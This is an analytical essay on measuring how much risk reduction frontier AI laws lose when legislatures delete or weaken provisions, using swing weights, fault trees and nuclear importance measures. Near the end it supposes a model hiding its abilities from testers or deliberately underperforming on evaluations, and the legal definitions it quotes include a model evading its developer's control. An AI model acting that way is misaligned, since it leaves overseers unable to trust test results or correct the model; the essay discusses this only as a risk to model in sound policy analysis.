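# Weighting the provisions an AI law loses by how much risk each would have reduced

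## Counting deleted clauses and weighting them

A frontier AI law places duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do so on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

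Legislatures often weaken AI bills between the first draft and the final text. The simplest way to describe the loss is to count clauses, so a law that keeps eight out of ten is 80% intact. But a count gives every clause the same value. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish the languages that a new model supports, and it also requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Each counts as one clause, but losing the second would clearly be worse. The alternative is to weight each clause by how much risk it would have reduced.

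### What the laws are for and what they contain

These laws target large and fairly specific harms. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois target the same risks, and the EU's list adds harmful manipulation.

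SB 53 aims to gather evidence as well as prevent such incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to the dilemma that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. Companies therefore design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the means to check the companies' claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested. The aim of gathering evidence makes a clause's value harder to estimate, because a reporting duty may prevent little harm this year and still lead to a better rule three years later.

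Most of what these laws require falls into seven groups of duties.

- A published safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk, and which it must then follow. SB 53 lists ten topics for it, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models.
- Pre-release testing is a duty to examine a model for dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with the model.
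- A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's models or safety practices by an outside body. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.
- Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority, within a fixed time, when a model has caused serious harm or behaved in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. California generally allows 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours.
- Whistleblower protection is a ban on retaliation against employees who report dangers or breaches of the law.
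- Security of models is a duty to guard a model's trained parameters against theft and tampering. (Engineers call these parameters "model weights"; they have nothing to do with the weights of provisions discussed below.)
- A duty or power to block release either forbids a developer to release a model above some level of risk or allows a government to stop the release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some releases on this ground, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted at the time.

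Duties in the same group can differ considerably in strength. SB 53's audit provision, for example, requires a large developer only to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. California has since begun to build the auditing profession that a stronger rule would need, with new laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

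Two further features affect all seven groups. The first is enforcement, the powers and penalties that give a company reason to obey. Under SB 53 a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation that is found. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of its Attorney General to find violations. If so, every duty in the statute reduces risk by less than its wording suggests.

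Coverage is the share of expected harm that comes from the developers, models and activities the law applies to. SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. Even a strict framework rule doesn't reduce the risk from a developer the law doesn't cover. The arithmetic below holds enforcement and coverage fixed.

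### Two measures of what survives

A provision is one duty, power, right or definition in a law that a legislature can keep, weaken or delete without changing the others. Dilution is the loss of expected risk reduction between an earlier and a later text of the same law. The clause count is the share of provisions that survive, each counted once. Weighted retention is the share of the law's expected risk reduction that survives.

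To compute either, give each provision a number r for the fraction of it that the later text keeps. An untouched provision has r = 1, a deleted one has r = 0, and a weakened one falls somewhere between. Suppose a bill's reporting deadline slips from 72 hours to 15 days. The clause is still there, and r depends on how much of a prompt report's value a late one retains. For weighted retention, each provision also needs a weight w, its share of the law's total expected risk reduction, so that the weights sum to one. For a law with n provisions:

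Clause count: C = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Weighted retention: W = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Dilution, as a share of what the earlier text would have achieved, is then 1 − W.

An advantage of counting deleted clauses is that two people who know nothing about AI can do it and reach much the same figure. Some scholars of parliaments have used counts for similar reasons, and others have criticised them for it. In *Beyond the Party-Lens*, Behrens, Gschwend and Nyhuis criticise "indiscriminate measures" that tally amended articles and ignore their substance.

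The tally also varies with how the drafter divided the text. SB 53's framework duty is one provision or ten, depending on whether the analyst counts the duty or its list of topics. Tsebelis and Kalandrakis (1999), in *The European parliament and environmental legislation*, faced a similar problem in studying the European Parliament's amendments to laws on chemical pollutants. Several amendments dealt with the same issue in different places of one text, and some that the Parliament lost on procedural grounds reappeared in later laws. After correcting for both, they put the Parliament's success rate in their sample at 56%, against 49% in the official statistics. Weighted retention avoids the first of these problems, since an analyst who splits a provision into three can also split its weight into three, leaving the total unchanged.

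Neither measure covers anything that a legislature adds. Burns (2019), in *In the eye of the storm?*, avoided this gap by scoring whole laws. She rated the ambition of 75 EU environmental proposals on a five-point scale, first as the Commission proposed them and again as they passed. In one law about batteries, the Parliament gave cadmium batteries an extra year on the market but also brought mercury batteries under the rules. Burns judged that the two changes cancelled out, whereas an analyst who tracked only losses would have recorded a weaker law. Analysts therefore need to score an AI bill's new duties separately, on the same scale of risk reduction, before they call the final text weaker overall.

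### When the two measures disagree

The gap between the measures has a simple form. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together: it is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. The average of the products wr is W/n. The average weight is 1/n, because n weights sum to one, and the average of r is the clause count C. So

Cov(w, r) = W/n − C/n

and, multiplying through by n,

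W − C = n × Cov(w, r).

Weighted retention equals the clause count plus the number of provisions times the covariance of weight and retention. If heavy provisions survive about as well as light ones, the covariance is near zero and counting gives the right answer, however unequal the weights. If the deletions fall mainly on heavy provisions, the covariance is negative and the count understates the loss, while deletions that fall mainly on light provisions make the count overstate it. The two measures also agree when all the weights are equal, or when the legislature weakens every provision by the same fraction.

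In an invented example, a bill has ten provisions with weights of 30%, 25%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The legislature deletes the first two and leaves the rest unchanged. The clause count is then 80%, but weighted retention, the sum of the remaining weights, is 45%. The covariance between weight and retention is −0.035. Multiplying it by the number of provisions gives −0.35, so weighted retention is 35 percentage points lower than the clause count.

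Now vary which two provisions go:

| Weights of the two deleted provisions | Clause count | Weighted retention | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 80% | 45% | −35 |
| 25% and 6% | 80% | 69% | −11 |
| 10% and 10% (average weights, for comparison) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 3% and 2% | 80% | 95% | +15 |

The count is the same in each of these cases. It can also differ from weighted retention without a hostile lobby. If the legislature chose the two deleted provisions at random, weighted retention would average 80% over many draws, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. With only ten provisions and such unequal weights, chance alone can make the count a poor guide to a single law. Over a hundred laws, the errors would tend to cancel out unless something pushed them all in the same direction.

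### Where deletions tend to fall

Lobbying is the most obvious reason a law might lose the provisions that would have reduced risk most, because a company gains more by removing a duty that would change what it does than by fighting one it already meets. The legislative record gives this some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that were close to existing industry practice became law. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If the surviving provisions are largely ones that companies were already following, they probably reduce risk by less than the rejected ones would have.

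Third-party evaluation is the clearest case of a targeted deletion. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act made evaluation mandatory, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text omitted it. SB 53 gained a similar requirement in July 2025 and lost it before enactment. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) accused the technology lobby of gutting enforcement in that earlier California bill while the bill itself survived. The pattern predates AI legislation. Burns concludes that the European Parliament loses influence where its amendments would impose substantial costs on member states or large industries.

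All of this is evidence that costlier provisions are more likely to be deleted. For that to produce a negative covariance, costlier provisions must also tend to reduce more risk, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Tsebelis and Kalandrakis graded the amendments in their sample by significance. They classed 15% as important or very important and fewer than 30% as insignificant, and found that an amendment had the same chance of acceptance whatever its grade. That is close to a zero covariance, in which case a count is right on average. Their grades measured legislative importance, not harm prevented, and they studied what a parliament managed to insert into laws, so the finding applies only loosely to deleted AI provisions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the important clauses are always deleted first.

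Some inexpensive provisions may deserve a heavy weight. CSIS reports a common view among researchers on frontier AI safety that whistleblower protection is highly effective and costs little. Nobody has measured this for AI companies, but it is plausible because employees see things that regulators cannot, and a ban on retaliation requires no laboratory and delays no product. On the cost argument, such a provision should survive easily, and most of the frameworks in the comparison do contain one. But the first version of RAISE had whistleblower protections that, according to CSIS, the legislature later removed, so a heavy provision can evidently be lost even when it is inexpensive.

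Some expensive provisions, on the other hand, may deserve little weight. Illinois kept its annual audit, which should be among the most valuable clauses in any state's law if the lobbying account is right. But METR describes it as a procedural audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports, and does not have to judge whether the models are safe. This may be hard to avoid at present because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing rules mostly require companies to have some safety policy and contain few substantive standards for an auditor to apply. A developer with a vague framework could pay for the audit every year, pass it, and run much the same risks as before. Similarly, the weight of the evaluation duties that California and New York dropped depends on what the evaluators would have had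 to test and whether a bad result would have changed anything.

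## What a provision's weight measures

A provision's weight rests on its swing, the change in expected harm when the provision goes from absent to present while everything else stays the same. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. If a provision lowers the yearly chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 0.9%, expected deaths fall from ten a year to nine, and the swing is one death a year. Writing H for expected harm and s for the swing:

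sᵢ = H(law without provision i) − H(law with provision i)

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The second formula is exact only if the provisions work independently of each other, and the arithmetic below assumes that they do.

### Why importance needs a range

The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ on several attributes. A common method scores each option from 0 to 100 on every attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out that many analysts set these weights by asking how important each attribute is, a question with "no mathematical definition". They cite Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who in 1976 asked instead which attributes a person would rather move from their worst level to their best. Detlof von Winterfeldt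 and Ward Edwards developed this into swing weighting.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give an example about renting a flat. A tenant values a $20 cut in rent exactly as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. When rent and distance are each scored from 0 to 100 across the available flats, the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter journey 50, so rent must have five times the weight of distance to make the two equal in value. If the available flats instead ranged only from 5 to 15 miles from work, the shorter journey would be worth 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight. The relative weight of distance falls because the flats differ less in distance, even though the tenant's preferences haven't changed.

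AI provisions have ranges too. "Incident reporting matters more than whistleblower protection" could be a claim about the difference between a 72-hour reporting duty and none, or between a 72-hour duty and a 15-day one. A person could sensibly accept the claim in the first sense and reject it in the second.

People who give importance scores tend to overlook that an attribute's weight should depend on its range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of flats and of sites for gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute and asked again. The students failed to adjust their weights properly, although the instructions told them to take ranges into account. Fischer (1995) found the same insensitivity in two further experiments. The participants were not experts on AI law, but respondents to any survey that asks how important audits are might well give the same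 answer before and after every company had hired an auditor.

Swing weighting usually starts with every attribute at its worst. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on invasive species, criticises this starting point as unnatural for its problem. For an AI law, it would mean weighting an audit clause by imagining a statute that contained nothing else, not even a penalty. Comparing the full draft with the same draft minus one provision makes more sense for measuring dilution.

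### Moral importance, feasibility and cost

A provision can be morally important and still have a small swing. Many people would support a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers because it is wrong to punish honest employees, even if the ban never prevents a catastrophe. That is a good reason to enact it, but it adds nothing to the swing. A provision aimed at a terrible harm can also have a small swing. For example, a rule against helping people build biological weapons prevents little if every developer already takes the precautions it requires.

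Political feasibility is the chance that a provision will pass. An advocate deciding what to fight for should multiply that chance by the swing, but an analyst measuring dilution should leave it out. Otherwise a provision that was always likely to be deleted gets a low weight, and its deletion looks like a small loss.

Cost to companies should be measured separately from the swing, since a legislator may want to compare the two to see how much a provision reduces risk per dollar. Cost still affects the swing indirectly. Companies are less likely to take expensive precautions on their own, so a law that requires those precautions can reduce risk by more.

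### What developers would do anyway

Let m be the harm prevented if every covered developer takes some precaution. Let p be the fraction of that benefit that would arrive without the law, and q the fraction that arrives with it. Then

s = m(q − p).

Suppose that published safety frameworks would prevent ten units of harm if every developer had one, and that a law achieves full compliance. If voluntary publication already provides 90% of that benefit, the law's swing is one unit. If it provides 50%, the same law's swing is five units.

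p should reflect what companies would do over the life of the law, which may differ from what they do today. If each company that publishes a framework had a 10% chance of dropping it every year, 90% of the frameworks would remain after one year and 59% after five. A duty that kept them all in place would make little difference at first but much more later. Current practice can also overstate p if some companies published frameworks because they expected a law or hoped to avoid one.

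In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped a voluntary commitment to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had published the original policy in 2023 as the first framework of this kind, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's reason for the change, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

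This barely affects the swing for a duty to publish a framework. Anthropic still publishes one, and has added regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Such a duty would not have prevented the change, because the developer largely decides what its framework promises.

The change matters more for a power to block dangerous releases, but how much more depends on how seriously the analyst took the old commitment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a power would make Anthropic hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time. An analyst who believed the pledge might also have put the chance of a voluntary pause at 90%, so the law would have added nothing at this company. If the analyst now puts that chance at 5%, the law adds 85 percentage points. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They also note that the commitment was always conditional, because an escape clause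 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. An analyst who shared their view might have started at 20%, so the law's contribution would rise only from 70 points to 85.

Anthropic's argument also affects m. If a pause by one company mostly lets less careful rivals take the lead, it may prevent little harm, whereas a rule that binds every company could prevent a great deal. Although the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, Williams and Freund, who criticise parts of the new policy, agree that the problem is real. They add that the argument implies Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. If that happens, the swing of every framework duty will rise even if the law stays the same.

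A weight therefore needs a date, because a company can change its policy. Anthropic's went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, and the company updated it again in May.

### Other rules already in force

Existing rules reduce a swing in much the same way as voluntary practice does. Suppose one audit has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and a second, independent audit has the same chance. The second matters only in the 40% of cases where the first finds nothing, so it adds 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points. The second audit adds less if its auditor reads the same documents and asks the same questions as the first. It could add more by examining something different, such as the model itself instead of the company's paperwork.

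The White House has now created such an overlap. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a joint commitment that includes independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the 31st. That deadline is one day before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and a year before Illinois's annual audits begin.

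An audit mandate enacted now would thus add less at those six companies than it would have a year ago. How much less is uncertain, because the pledges are voluntary and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline. If the accord has a 50% chance of producing audits as good as the mandated ones, and otherwise produces nothing useful, it halves the mandate's swing at the six. The swing stays the same at developers that did not sign. The mandate would also keep the audits going if the companies lost interest or a later administration dropped the accord, and Anthropic's change of policy is a reason to give that possibility some weight.

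Where outside evaluators are already at work, a duty to respond to their findings could have a larger swing than a duty to commission another audit, because a finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at how companies had responded to outside evaluations of their models. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the share they neglected could be much lower.

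Federal and state incident reporting now overlap as well. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force behind the December deadlines has told AI companies to report incidents. This lowers the swing of a state's reporting duty only to the extent that the federal reports reach someone who can act on them as the state would have.

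### Provisions that are weakened but kept

When a legislature weakens a provision, the fraction r that survives is a ratio of two swings:

r = [H(absent) − H(weakened)] / [H(absent) − H(full)]

This formula does not include the amount of surviving text. Take the reporting deadline that slips from 72 hours to 15 days. Suppose 40% of a prompt report's value comes from helping others contain the incident and 60% from helping regulators learn from it. If a late report keeps 10% of the first and 95% of the second, r is 0.04 + 0.57, or 0.61. The provision keeps about three-fifths of its effect even though the deadline is five times as long. For a fast-spreading cyberattack, r would be much lower, because nearly all of a prompt report's value would come from containment.

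Changing a few words can also remove most of a provision's effect. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that outside evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. An amendment that deleted those two conditions from an audit clause might leave 95% of the clause's wording intact. But the company could then edit the report and reward a favourable one, so r might be close to zero. It could even be negative if a worthless audit reassured regulators who would otherwise have investigated themselves.

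Narrow triggers have a similar effect. Anthropic's policy describes in some detail how outside experts will review its risk reports, but it guarantees a full review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its current models did not yet require such a review. Suppose a law required a review of every report, and a legislature then added these two conditions. If one report in ten covered a highly capable model and half of those were significantly redacted, the duty would apply to 5% of reports. But r would probably be higher than 5%, because the most capable models carry more of the risk. If they carried 60% of it, spread evenly between redacted and unredacted reports, and reviews worked equally well for all reports, r would be 30%.

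### Whether anyone can know a swing

One objection is that nobody can observe a swing, because it compares the world with a provision to the same world without it, and only one of them exists. The harms are also so rare that even a very good provision might not measurably change the statistics for decades.

However, anyone who ranks bills by how well they would reduce risk is already making judgements about swings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress and calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest. That bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The rival MONITOR Act would require approval before release and leave the testing to independent organisations. The article calls the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait for most of its measures the bill's biggest problem, given the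 pace of AI progress. A delay doesn't change the bill's eventual powers and matters mainly because of the harm that could occur in the meantime, so "strongest" is hard to read as a claim about legal powers alone. Counting clauses to measure risk reduction also involves a judgement about swings, because it assumes that they are all equal.

This reply shows that swings are hard to avoid, not that anyone's estimates are good. Still, ranking bills doesn't always require exact numbers. *Robust decision analysis* describes a method in which an expert makes comparisons that rule out some sets of weights, and the analyst works out the best and worst results under those that remain. If one bill comes out ahead under all the remaining sets, the ranking holds. Anyone can also check parts of a swing, such as whether a company publishes a framework, has hired an auditor or has dropped a promise. The hard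 part is m, the harm that a precaution prevents when a company takes it.

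## Causal models that link a provision to a reduction in risk

One way to estimate how much harm a precaution prevents is to break the estimate into smaller quantities that are easier to judge. A causal model lists the events that lead to a harm and gives each one a probability. The analyst works out which of those probabilities a legal provision would change, then calculates the risk with and without the provision. The difference between the two is the provision's swing.

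### Building a model and deleting clauses from it

A simple model takes five steps.

1. Choose a harm and a period, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage within the next year.
2. List the events that must all happen before the harm occurs.
3. Estimate the probability of each event, on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened.
4. Mark the probabilities that each provision changes, and estimate them both with and without the provision.
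5. Multiply the probabilities together for the full law. Then put back the "without" figure for a deleted provision and multiply again.

These probabilities are conditional on the assumption in step 3. The condition matters because a company whose testing has just missed a danger may also be worse than average at security.

In an invented example, there is a 0.1 chance each year that a new model has a capability criminals could use in an attack. The attack succeeds only if testing misses the capability, security fails to keep criminals away from it, and the response comes too late to stop them. The law contains duties to test models, secure them and report incidents. Incident reporting improves the response by warning the authorities sooner.

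| Event | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability arises | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Testing misses it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Security fails | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Response fails | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Harm (all four multiplied) | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The law's value is the difference, 1.4 percentage points. If the legislature deletes the testing duty, the chance that testing misses the capability goes back to 0.8 and the other figures stay as they are:

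0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6%

Harm rises by 0.6 points, which is 43% of the law's value. This is the testing duty's deletion loss, meaning what a law loses when a legislature removes a provision, or a set of provisions, from the full text. Other deletions work the same way:

| Deleted | Harm | Points lost | Share of the law's value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.60% | 0.60 | 43% |
| Security | 1.25% | 0.25 | 18% |
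| Reporting | 1.20% | 0.20 | 14% |
| Testing and reporting | 1.92% | 0.92 | 66% |
| All three | 2.40% | 1.40 | 100% |

The separate losses for testing and reporting add up to 57%, but deleting both loses 66%. The reporting duty lowers the failure rate at the response stage from 0.6 to 0.5, which prevents a sixth of the harm from attacks that reach that stage. Without the testing duty, more attacks reach it, so a sixth of the harm amounts to 0.32 points instead of 0.2.

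Successive safeguards are therefore partial substitutes. Each would have stopped some of the same attacks as the others, so each matters more once another is gone. Adding up the losses from single deletions understates the damage to a bill that has lost several safeguards. Dividing each swing by the sum of all the swings is correct for independent provisions, but here it overstates the damage, putting the loss from deleting testing and reporting at 76%. Recomputing the whole chain for the final text is safer.

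### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

The calculation above follows one path through an event tree. An event tree starts from a triggering event, here the dangerous capability, and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. Other branches can also add to the expected harm. With the law in force, for example, there is a 1.0% chance that testing and security both fail but the response succeeds. If a contained attack still does a tenth of the damage of an uncontained one, the analyst should add 1.0% of that smaller damage to the expected harm.

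A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and joins them with AND and OR gates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to break into a company. The attacker must get into the company's systems and also run malicious code there, which makes an AND gate. Getting in is possible either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, which makes an OR gate. For independent events,

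AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If deception works 30% of the time and the software flaw 20%, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. A provision that halves the success rate of deception lowers this only to 32%, because the attacker can still exploit the flaw. Provisions that guard alternative routes are thus complements, worth more together than separately. The same authors also use a gate for attackers who can try only one route. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but using one method makes the other too risky. If thieves always pick the easier method, a provision that only makes the other method harder has no swing.

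Both kinds of tree come from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Their first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

A Bayesian network is more flexible than a tree. Its nodes stand for variables, and its arrows show how the variables influence each other. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or infect a device. Its nodes include an AI model's command of language and the quality of an organisation's email filter, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

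The paper cites an experiment in which automated AI phishing had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. Suppose attackers have access to this AI half the time, and the filter lets through one email in five. The chance that an email arrives and the recipient clicks is then 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12), or 6.6%. A provision that cut attackers' access to AI from half the time to a quarter would lower that chance to 4.5%.

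Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. Learning that an employee has clicked raises the probability that the attacker used AI from 50% to 82%. Analysts can use this kind of updating to revise a provision's estimated effect as incident reports come in. However, the network can require many estimates, since a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot directly represent feedback, such as defenders and attackers reacting to each other.

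### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they decide which parts of a reactor deserve the most care. They use importance measures, which compare the chance of an accident under different assumptions about one component. Let Q be the chance of an accident as things stand, Q(fails) the chance if the component is certain to fail, and Q(works) the chance if it never fails. In this notation, the definitions that Haugen and Rausand give in *Importance of Basic Events* are:

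Risk achievement worth = Q(fails) / Q

Risk reduction worth = Q / Q(works)

Birnbaum importance = Q(fails) − Q(works)

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends using risk reduction worth to choose which features to improve and risk achievement worth to choose which to keep reliable. Risk achievement worth is the right measure for a deleted clause, because deletion removes protection the full text would have given.

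It matches only if the component is the legal clause, not the safeguard it requires. When testing always misses the danger, harm in the example doubles to 2.0%, so testing has a risk achievement worth of 2.0. But some companies would test their models without a law, so deleting the testing duty raises the miss rate only to 0.8 and harm to 1.6%. The duty's risk achievement worth is 1.6% divided by 1.0%, or 1.6. Subtracting one and multiplying by the current harm of 1.0% gives the swing of 0.6 points. Security is the most important of the three safeguards, at 2.5, but the security duty scores only 1.25, below the testing duty's 1.6, because it improves security so little.

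Risk reduction worth would suit a proposal to strengthen a safeguard. It cannot rank the three safeguards in this example, because the ratio is infinite for each. Making any one of them perfect would prevent the harm altogether.

The swing can also be calculated from Birnbaum importance. For testing, this importance is 2.0 points, the difference between 2.0% and zero. The duty lowers the miss rate by 0.3, so the swing is again 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. Haugen and Rausand say a possible weakness of this measure is that it ignores how likely the component is to fail. But this is convenient for an AI law, because it separates the technical question of how much testing matters from the legal question of how much the duty changes testing.

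The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, warned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that analysts usually calculate importance measures for one component at a time, although a group of components can matter even when no single one does. A legislature could likewise remove most of a law's effect by deleting several provisions that each look minor.

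### A method for estimating AI risk

The most developed attempt to put numbers into such models for AI is the six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They designed the method for the risks that the EU's Code of Practice treats as systemic, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reports the results.

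The method begins by dividing a field of risk into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, and the team modelled nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The second step is to write each scenario as a product:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

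The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the attack, such as gaining access or moving through the victim's network. In the third step, the team uses historical rates, case studies and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

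The remaining steps account for AI. The team chooses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what an AI model can do. It then asks experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discuss the answers as a group and revise them. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

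Collecting expert estimates is slow. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each of nine experts, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

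AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the apparent reductions are partly due to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers also apply to the AI systems of October 2025, which are far behind today's.

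The structure of a risk model is more useful than its numbers for weighting a law's provisions, because it shows where each provision could act. A reporting duty might reduce the damage per successful attack by helping other companies defend themselves, while a security duty might reduce the number of attackers who can use a powerful AI model. But the cyber risk models assume that attackers already have full use of the AI, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying a model they can download. To estimate the effect of a duty that restricts access, an analyst has to add a step for how attackers gain it.

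For instance, a scenario might cause $100 million of damage a year without AI and $250 million if attackers have full use of AI. If a security duty lowers the chance of full use from 80% to 60%, expected damage falls from $220 million to $190 million a year. The duty's swing is therefore $30 million a year, although the published method would have given it a swing of zero.

### Shared causes and missing pathways

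The weights in the three-safeguard example depend on assumptions that may be wrong. The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last three columns give the share of the law's value that would be lost if each duty were removed.

| Version of the example | Harm with the law | Law's value (points) | Testing | Security | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 1.40 | 43% | 18% | 14% |
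| One danger in five defeats every safeguard | 2.3% | 0.84 | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| A second route that only the response can stop | 2.0% | 1.60 | 38% | 16% | 25% |
| Testing duty changes practice at few developers | 1.4% | 1.04 | 23% | 33% | 26% |

Safeguards may fail together. Step 3 requires conditional probabilities, but analysts often use average failure rates because nobody has estimated anything better. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

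In the second row of the table, each safeguard fails as often on average as before, but they all fail together in one case in five, with or without the law. This could happen if a model hid its abilities from the testers and the security and response teams then relied on the mistaken test result. Harm under the law more than doubles, and the law's value falls by 40%. But the ranking of the three duties stays the same, and their shares change only moderately.

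Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate based on the test results will be too low at once. Analysts can represent a shared cause by adding a node that influences several safeguards, but they can't do this for every possible link, because the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. It makes sense to model only the one or two shared causes that seem most important.

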